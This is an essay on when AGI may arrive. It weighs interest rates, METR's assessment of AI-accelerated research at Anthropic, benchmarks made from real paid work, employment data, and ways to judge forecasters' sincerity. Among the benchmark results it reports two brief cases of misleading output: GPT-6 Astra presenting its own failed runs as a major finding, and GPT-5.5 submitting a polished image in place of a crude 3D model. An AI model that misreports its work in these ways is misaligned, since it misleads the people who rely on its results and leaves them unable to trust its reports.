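Share prices depend on which company wins, but interest rates don't. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, would be high. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. Both hopes and fears about AGI should therefore push rates up. A standard approximation is

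r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth in what people consume. The term ρ measures how strongly people prefer to have money sooner, including the chance that they won't live to spend it, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer.

Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. Growth of 2% then gives a real rate of 3%. If consumption grew in 2030 by the 17.1% that Anthropic's staff seem to expect for the economy, the real rate for that year would be about 18%. Even if investors gave such growth only a 20% chance, and 2% growth an 80% chance, the rate for lending over that year would nearly double, to just under 6%.

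Actual rates have been far below that. For most of 2025, ten-year US government bonds that protect against inflation yielded about 2% a year. Cyprus Mail reports that bond yields were rising in autumn 2026, but heavy borrowing to build data centres, government deficits and fear of inflation can all raise yields even if nobody expects AGI. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had convinced investors that explosive growth was coming, yields should have risen.

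The bond market could be wrong. A trader who is sure that rates are too low may have to pay for the bet for years before other investors agree. Most bond traders also don't study AI closely, and they may have underestimated it as badly as most survey respondents did.

The formula also treats everyone as sharing in the growth. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, ordinary workers who feared for their jobs would save more, which would push interest rates down. The unemployment that Anthropic's staff predict could have that effect even in a booming economy.

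Low interest rates suggest that bond investors don't expect rapid economic growth, which is a reason to doubt Amodei's forecast of rapid transformation. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect growth to lag far behind AI's abilities, so even if the investors are right, low rates are only weak evidence against Legg's forecast of minimal AGI.

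## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Most of the evidence behind the shortest forecasts comes from inside AI companies, where bond traders can't see it. Those forecasts now depend on the claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development. If it has, forecasts based on trends from before 2026 put AGI too far in the future.

### The feedback loop

AI models already write code, run experiments and analyse results for the people who build them. This speeds up development of the next model, which can then take on more of the work. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI designs its own successors with little or no human involvement.

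The work that people still have to do weakens the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Suppose AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 28, so the researcher is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the 80% instantly, she would be only five times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks this could slow progress, because tasks that are hard to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

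Computing power is another limit, since researchers have to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast had put AGI in the 2050s, now works at METR. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Making researchers r times as fast then makes algorithms improve only √r times as fast. Companies also make progress by training on more chips, which faster researchers don't supply. If better algorithms and more chips used to contribute equally, the overall pace of progress, compared with the old one, is

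pace = (√r + 1) / 2

Making researchers 3.6 times as fast would speed up AI research by only about 45%. To double its pace, they would have to become nine times as fast. Cotra puts the required speedup at four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else.

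### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold, and it invited METR to check.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw material including scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too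 sensitive.

To measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence they had seen, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

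The unreleased models affected the estimate. Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models, was 1.7. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of the unreleased models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

METR then looked for the cause. The company's training compute was growing, but no faster than before. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting people rather than working alone. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence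 in that finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

In informal Slack polls, staff reported much larger gains, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already reported that engineers were producing eight times as much code, but said this almost certainly overstated their gain in productivity.

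Cotra is struck by how close the figure of 12 is to her own estimate of ten. But in the formula above, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to researchers working 2.6 to 25 times as fast, so almost any answer from the staff would have seemed to fit.

### The forecasts move to 2027

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the faster pace came from AI. An index rising 1.9 times as fast as before has sped up by 90%. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation would give about 1.2 if the overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, and 2.6 if it were 3 times.

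On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) adopted the 1.7 figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and calculated that, at that figure, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In July they had found that AI was progressing at about 75% of the scenario's speed on the measures they graded.

The group's forecasters now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. The forecasters define AGI as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which is an earlier forecast than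 Hassabis's.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's simulation, keeping only runs in which AI has raised the pace 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgment, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of research work that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
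| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The simulation also gives later dates if one assumes that AI had already raised the pace 1.2-fold by May, because the acceleration since then would have been more gradual.

A bigger problem is that such a fast pace was very unlikely under the group's model. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. A 4% chance means odds of 24 to 1 against, so making the claim more likely than not would take new evidence at least 24 times as probable if the claim were true as if it were false. An estimate with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 is hardly that strong by itself. The forecasters had other evidence too, and they suspect that the model was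 wrong, but they could not establish why.

Mowshowitz thought such a model had been too slow to give serious weight to the companies' statements. He still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the report made him much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling without a shortage of computing power refutes the strongest claims that computing power limits progress. But it doesn't show what will happen when AI does most of the work and a company has far more ideas than chips to test them on. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, and research can't quickly make those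 runs cheaper.

### Choosing which experiment to run

Choosing the wrong experiments or research direction can waste a lot of time and computing power. Researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste", and many have expected people to keep an advantage in it. AI with better taste than its developers could ease one of the limits on the loop. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulation runs that match the 1.7-fold pace. In September 2026, AI's taste in the median run equals that of a median researcher. They inferred that level from the pace, so it is not separate evidence that AI has good taste.

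Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that some people who work with agents at OpenAI said the agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that people had to check closely. Those who worked on pretraining credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. But they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one of them credited Codex with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for much longer.

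### How well the estimate holds up

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed parts include most of the reasoning behind the 80% guess, on which the 1.7 figure depends. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than it should on a question this important.

Outsiders can still examine the chart of index scores. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) had Claude redraw it in several ways and found that a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. If 80% of that smaller increase came from AI, the AI-driven pace would be about 1.5 times the earlier rate rather than 1.7. A jump could come from a single larger model, and there is less reason to expect it to repeat.

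METR lists other reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, the estimated acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on those may overstate progress on ordinary research. Naam found that agents at OpenAI and Google did far worse on real work than on benchmarks, but could not make the same comparison for Anthropic, which has not released such detailed data. METR may also have underestimated the pace, since some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' practical effects.

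OpenAI's figures are the nearest thing to a second measurement. On its internal version of the same index, OpenAI found that its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for leading models since late 2024.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of starting point. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which arrived in 2024. OpenAI compared its progress with a period after that change, while METR's comparison period began before it. Anthropic may also have gained more from AI than OpenAI has. Because both the companies and the baselines differ, outsiders can't separate the two explanations.

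### METR's independence

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could deny it access in the future. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project. The co-author declined, and METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw. No METR employee owned Anthropic shares, but METR acknowledged in May that some employees had strong social ties to people at AI companies.

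METR's record suggests that these ties have not made it deferential. In May, it concluded that the evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the company's case, and it criticised the report's staff survey. Alongside the November study, Anthropic published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration.

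Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he thought revealing what drove the acceleration would have given away commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

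Cotra had not worked on the study and had read only the redacted public version. She concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company had told investors it "may imminently meet". She wrote that the feedback loop, simply extrapolated, would lead to superintelligence within a year. But she agreed with critics that the debate needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

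### When the company holds the evidence

McCandlish's reason for the redactions is plausible, but a company with weak evidence could give the same reason, so readers can infer little about the quality of the material from Anthropic's decision to withhold it. METR saw both the hidden and the public evidence and said the hidden evidence was more informative. That is a better guide to its quality, but it is the judgment of one small team, whose members disagreed among themselves.

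Anthropic's financial interest doesn't show which way to correct the estimate either. The company was about to sell shares based on a plan to use AI to build better AI, so a doubled pace of research would help the sale. But crossing the threshold would also commit it to stronger security and closer monitoring of its own research, which gave it a reason to report less acceleration than there was. METR found an error that understated the acceleration.

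Cotra, Davidson, Kokotajlo and Lifland all became more alarmed in the same week, but they were reacting largely to the same report, so their views are not four independent confirmations. Cotra also thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post. If the estimate of a doubled pace is wrong, much of the case for 2027 fails too. Outsiders will be able to test part of that estimate as Anthropic releases the models behind the highest scores.

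The case for 2029 depends much less on the hidden evidence. If progress stayed at twice its old pace, the three years to the end of 2029 would bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. At 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, they would bring almost four.

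## Whether the abilities show up in ordinary work

Sceptics say that if AI could soon do most intellectual work, employers would already be buying it instead of hiring people, and official figures would show fewer office jobs or more output per worker. Marcus argued similarly in the summer of 2026 that companies would not be rehiring staff if the singularity had arrived.

The lack of visible effects on jobs is a better argument against people who say AGI is already here, as Jensen Huang does, than against forecasts of 2029. AGI that arrives in 2028 couldn't have eliminated jobs in 2026. The missing effects count against a 2029 forecast only if they indicate that today's models are weaker than their benchmark scores suggest, or that they are improving too slowly. Tests made from real paid work are a more direct way to check this than job figures, because researchers can test a model the day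 it comes out, while companies may need years to change how they work.

### Tests made from paid jobs

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already done professionally, including 3D models, floor plans, animated adverts and data analysis. The median project time was 11.5 hours and the median price was $200. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The test leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client.

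*AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that the best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, by July 2026. Some of the gain came from a better setup, which included a second agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with the professionals' average charge of $633, and someone would still have to pick out the failures.

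Failed work can be hard to spot. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show GPT-5.5's 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. Only a judge who opened the 3D file would notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate almost three times as high as human judges did.

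Results on the Remote Labor Index also undermine a common way of forecasting AGI. METR's time horizons depend on long tasks being harder for AI than short ones, which is true of programming. But on the index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music. A longer time horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to when AI will be able to do other freelance work.

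AI models look much more capable on GDPval, OpenAI's test. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks. Another expert compares the AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which, according to Epoch AI. In the first results, in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% that December, Fortune (2025) reported, and GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

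GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of GDPval's tasks but on 6% of the Remote Labor Index's. Part of the difference is that GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, slides and spreadsheets, which models handle far better than the animation and 3D design in the Remote Labor Index. Models also start each GDPval task with all the information they need, whereas in most jobs finding it is a large part of the work.

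On 2 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of AI models on work tasks. In its finance task, a fund is buying most of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score across the test's 11 fields, 12%, and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters held some models back in cybersecurity and biology, but they don't explain the zeros in law. The startups that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they benefit if models appear to need more of it.

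Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for employees, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a major finding. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met Epoch's standard.

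| Test | Earlier score | Latest score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (September 2025) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | Comparisons in which experts rate the AI's work at least as good as a professional's |
| AutomationBench | 13.3% (OpenAI's best model before Astra) | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) | Performance on business workflows |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | Projects a reasonable client would accept |
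| GDPx | – | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) | Long assignments completed in a simulated workplace |

The latest AutomationBench score comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. AI has improved quickly on all three tests that have an earlier score. But the scores are lowest where the AI has to find its own information or deliver something a client would pay for, and even these tests are easier than a job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a model could score highly on both and still be unable to replace anyone.

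### Developers with and without AI

AI is better at programming than at most other work, but the best-known experiment on programmers found that it slowed them down. Between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

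Models have improved so much since then that the result no longer applies to current ones. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten developers from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers needed 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

METR thinks its estimates of how much AI speeds up developers are probably too low. Some developers refused to join the study because they didn't want to work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. If this developer had one such task and ten others that took two hours each with or without AI, all the work would take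 40 hours by hand and 22 with AI, so AI would nearly double the developer's speed. A study that included only the ten ordinary tasks would find no benefit.

Coding is also only part of producing software, about 25–35% of the work according to Dubach (2026). If the share is 30% and AI doubles the speed of coding, a project still takes 85% as long as before.

### What companies buy and what they gain

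About a quarter of US businesses used AI in late 2026, according to Census Bureau surveys, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. Even an effect of a fraction of a percent would count.

Companies lose some of the benefit of AI because they can easily save time in one department and lose it in another. In a 2025 survey that Jones describes, 40% of 1,150 US workers said that in the previous month they had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to redo. The organisations behind the survey estimated the cost at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000, or $900 per person.

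Other companies have cut staff and then changed their minds. Marcus calls this the "Klarna Effect", after the Swedish payments company, which said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents and began recruiting people again the following year. He quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that some executives now say they need to hire because of AI's costs and limits, and that others want people back after layoffs. These companies misjudged what AI could do when they made the cuts. That is a good reason to distrust an executive who announces that AI has replaced a department, but it is weaker evidence about what models will be able to do in 2028.

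Companies are nevertheless spending heavily on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI together reportedly took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $108 billion a year. Customers would be unlikely to keep increasing their spending this fast if they got nothing from the models, so the revenue is strong evidence that AI has some use at work.

Revenue is much weaker evidence of how close AI is to replacing people. A programmer who uses AI for an hour a day and one who hands it an entire project might pay the same subscription. Some customers are still experimenting and may stop paying if the experiments fail. The two companies' sales are only about 0.3% of Anthropic's $40 trillion figure for knowledge work.

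Sales can also understate what AI does, because competition keeps prices low and many people use free versions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. Almost none of that appears in GDP, which counts what people spend.

### Jobs and output

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, low by historical standards, but hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000 from the month before. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers typically lay off or dismiss each month.

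The pace has picked up. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 such job cuts in the first half of 2026, or roughly 17,000 a month. Both counts rely on what companies say. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than falling sales. It may also use AI instead of filling vacancies, and neither count includes those lost jobs because nobody is laid off.

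Meanwhile, the AI boom is creating work. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, which is more than all the layoffs it counted. In the unemployment rate, an electrician's new job offsets a graphic designer's lost one, though it doesn't help the designer. Goldman does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology.

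Productivity, or output per hour worked, should rise before unemployment does, because AI can make people faster without putting anyone out of work. Todd's figures may explain why AI has had no large effect on output so far. It assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most forecasters had expected. If those tasks were of average length and AI saved 30% of the time on each, it saved 1.7% of all working time. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that would add less than 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which often varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

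### Why the totals can stay flat

Companies adopt new technology slowly even when it works, because they have to rewrite procedures, retrain people and decide who is responsible when a machine makes a mistake. OpenAI itself noted when it introduced GDPval that the internet and smartphones took over a decade to go from invention to widespread use. Narayanan and Kapoor reach the same conclusion by comparing AI with electric motors. On the other hand, Stanford HAI found that generative AI had reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But a person can start using a chatbot more easily than a hospital can let one make decisions.

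A second reason, separate from slow adoption, is that an AI that does two-thirds of a task well may save very little, because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. Once it can do the whole task reliably, the employer can hand it over. Epoch AI has already seen this happen with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from their test, and Epoch now partly automates it. If many tasks are at 65% today, the economic effect could stay small for a while and then grow quickly.

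Jobs also include tasks that AI can't be tested on. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" an AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. He told it to start a business that would take him no more than 20 minutes a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for people who sell playground and water equipment, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. But Mollick notes that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. An AI could therefore meet his definition without replacing most of those jobs.

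Like most forecasters, Todd expected small effects by now, and wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Sceptics predicted the same, so the absence of large effects by late 2026 does little to show which view is right.

### What would count against the forecasts by 2028

A sceptic can fairly reply that a lag is a convenient explanation, because forecasters can claim they were right if AI transforms the economy and blame slow companies if it doesn't. Deciding now which figures will test the forecasts, and giving most weight to those that depend least on adoption, would keep forecasters from explaining away every disappointing result.

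The Remote Labor Index is the best candidate for a test of this. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the odds that the leading AI would complete a project rose about sevenfold, from 1 in 39 to roughly 1 in 5. If the odds kept rising at that rate, the success rate would pass 50% in the spring of 2027 and 90% around the end of that year. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and a better setup accounts for some of the rise, so a fair test should allow much more time. But if the best AI still fails more than half of these projects at the end of 2028, employers' caution won't explain the result, and it will be hard to argue that AGI is a year away.

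Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. She thinks there is a 10% chance that AI's abilities will fail to show up in ordinary work if AGI is going to arrive by then, and a 60% chance if it isn't. If she sees that failure, she should cut her forecast from 50% to about 14%.

Revenue is a weaker test because it depends partly on adoption. If AI did a tenth of the world's knowledge work at a fifth of its present cost, it would bring in about $800 billion a year. Revenue needn't reach that level before AGI arrives. But if OpenAI and Anthropic together were selling less than $300 billion a year by the end of 2028, their growth would have slowed to under 60% a year, which would suggest that customers had stopped finding new work for the models. A price war could produce the same figure, so usage would be worth checking too.

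Productivity is the weakest of the three. US output per hour has grown by about 2% a year on average since the Second World War. The same forecaster might think it is 70% likely to still be growing at that rate in 2028 if AGI is on the way, and 90% likely if it isn't. Seeing that growth should then lower her forecast only from 50% to 44%. It would be much stronger evidence against the view that AI will transform the economy almost at once. To reach the 17% growth that Anthropic's staff seem to expect in 2030, an economy growing at 2% or 3% in 2028 would have to speed up more than any large economy ever has.

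## How to tell a forecast from a promotional claim

Evidence helps someone choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Take an invented chief executive who says "AGI in three years". Suppose he would say this with probability 0.9 if he believed it, and also with probability 0.9 if he only wanted to sell shares. Anyone who hears him learns nothing about his sincerity. Now suppose he gives up something valuable because of his forecast, and that he would do so with probability 0.6 if he were sincere and 0.1 if he were selling. The rule for using such numbers is

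odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if sincere) / P(evidence if selling)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. It is 1 for the statement (0.9 / 0.9) and 6 for the sacrifice (0.6 / 0.1). After the sacrifice, a listener who thought sincerity and selling equally likely should move to odds of 6 to 1 in favor of sincerity, a probability of about 86%. One who began at 1 to 4 should move to 6 to 4, or 60%. If the executive declines a chance to make the sacrifice, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.9, and a listener who began at even odds should drop to about 31%.

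Daniel Kokotajlo made a sacrifice of this kind when he risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI. A company is about as likely to use a launch-day slogan whether or not AGI is near, so the slogan should not change the listener's opinion. Critics of hype sometimes forget that if executives would promise AGI whether or not it was near, their promises aren't evidence that it is far away.

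A sincere forecast can also be wrong. Suppose a listener is certain that the head of an AI company means what he says. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance he would forecast AGI by 2029 if it were coming by then, and a 70% chance he would if it weren't, because optimists tend to run AI companies. His forecast is then only about 1.3 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2029 as if it isn't, so a listener who gave it a 40% chance before hearing him should now give it about 46%.

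### Nine things to check

A speaker who defines AGI in advance can't later choose a definition to suit the result. In March 2026, Jensen Huang claimed that AGI had been achieved, relying on his interviewer's definition of a system that could build a technology company worth over $1 billion. Jacobs (2026) reports in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang didn't require the company to last, quoting him as saying "you didn't say forever".

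A forecast also needs a date, so that it can be proved wrong, and a probability, so that people can score it. A company that gives no probability can hedge through its choice of verb. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's blog post about its advice to the White House said "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, while the advice itself said that such systems "could emerge as soon as" then. The first wording suggests a chance above 50%, and the second might mean 25%.

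Intermediate predictions let people test a forecast while they can still act on it. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt wrote down how he would revise his view of Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, so readers can check whether he does. If by June 2026 AI was making research engineers three times as fast and usually finishing tasks of several weeks, he would raise his probability for that forecast from 6% to about 15%. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his own dates slightly later.

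Someone who only wants attention has little reason to publish a method that critics can check for flaws. But a simulation with dozens of inputs can produce a date, precise to the month, that only reflects its author's hunch. A published method is therefore better evidence that the forecaster is sincere than that the forecast is accurate.

Forecasters who respond to evidence should sometimes move their dates later as well as earlier. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a median answer of April 2030 in early 2025. The median was April 2033 in a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026, and by the second half of that year it had moved earlier again, to November 2030. Eli Lifland moved his own date later in December 2025, even though his group's best-known work has 2027 in its title. That is good evidence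 that he was sincere, because someone promoting a date has no reason to move it later until he has to.

A forecaster's past scores are the best evidence of accuracy, and failures count for more than successes. For example, two forecasters might both often say "90%", but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Each success is 1.5 times as likely to come from the better forecaster (0.9 / 0.6), but each failure is four times as likely to come from the worse one (0.4 / 0.1), so one failure outweighs three successes.

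The forecaster has to have a lot to lose by being wrong. Exame's *'Não haverá nada que humanos façam melhor que a IA'* (2026) calls Elon Musk almost a trillionaire. Losing a $1 million bet would hurt him about as much as losing 20 cents would hurt someone with $200,000. Embarrassment would hurt him more, but he can avoid it by not responding to the offer of a bet.

Finally, outsiders need evidence they can check, which the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic largely denied them.

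### Five statements compared

The table applies these checks to four well-known statements from autumn 2026 and to a sceptical one from mid-2026, when Gary Marcus wrote that "We won't see AGI this decade". According to Raj (2026), in *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*, Musk made his statement in a reply on X to a software executive who was discussing AI hackers.

| Check | Huang: AGI has arrived (September) | Musk: AI superhuman at "anything digital" (August) | Hassabis: AGI in two to three years (October) | AI Futures Project: 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028 (November) | Marcus: no AGI this decade |
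|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | None | Broad but usable | Demanding, though the role of physical skill is unclear | Yes, in two versions | Yes, the one Hassabis gave at Davos |
| Probability | None | None | None | Yes | None |
| Date | Already here | End of 2027 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | End of 2027 | End of the decade |
| Intermediate predictions | None | None | None | AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027 | A bet on ten tasks by the end of 2027 |
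| Published method | None | None | None | Yes | Arguments, but no calculation |
| Revisions | Changed the definition | Later each time since 2024 | Earlier during 2026 | Both ways | Date unchanged |
| Past scores | Made the same claim in March | Poor | Long forecasts not yet due | Progress ran at about 75% of *AI 2027*'s pace | Mixed |
| Cost of being wrong | Small | Small | Scientific reputation | Reputation, which is the group's main asset | Reputation and a small bet |
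| Checkable evidence | Astra is public, but he gave no standard for judging it | None offered | Little | Some, but the key report is heavily redacted | Mostly public failures of AI |

A statement could pass nearly every row of the table and still be false, so readers shouldn't add up the passes. The table is more useful for identifying what kind of claim someone has made. Huang's claim is a slogan, because OpenAI had trained Astra on his chips and he would probably have praised it in similar terms whether or not it was AGI.

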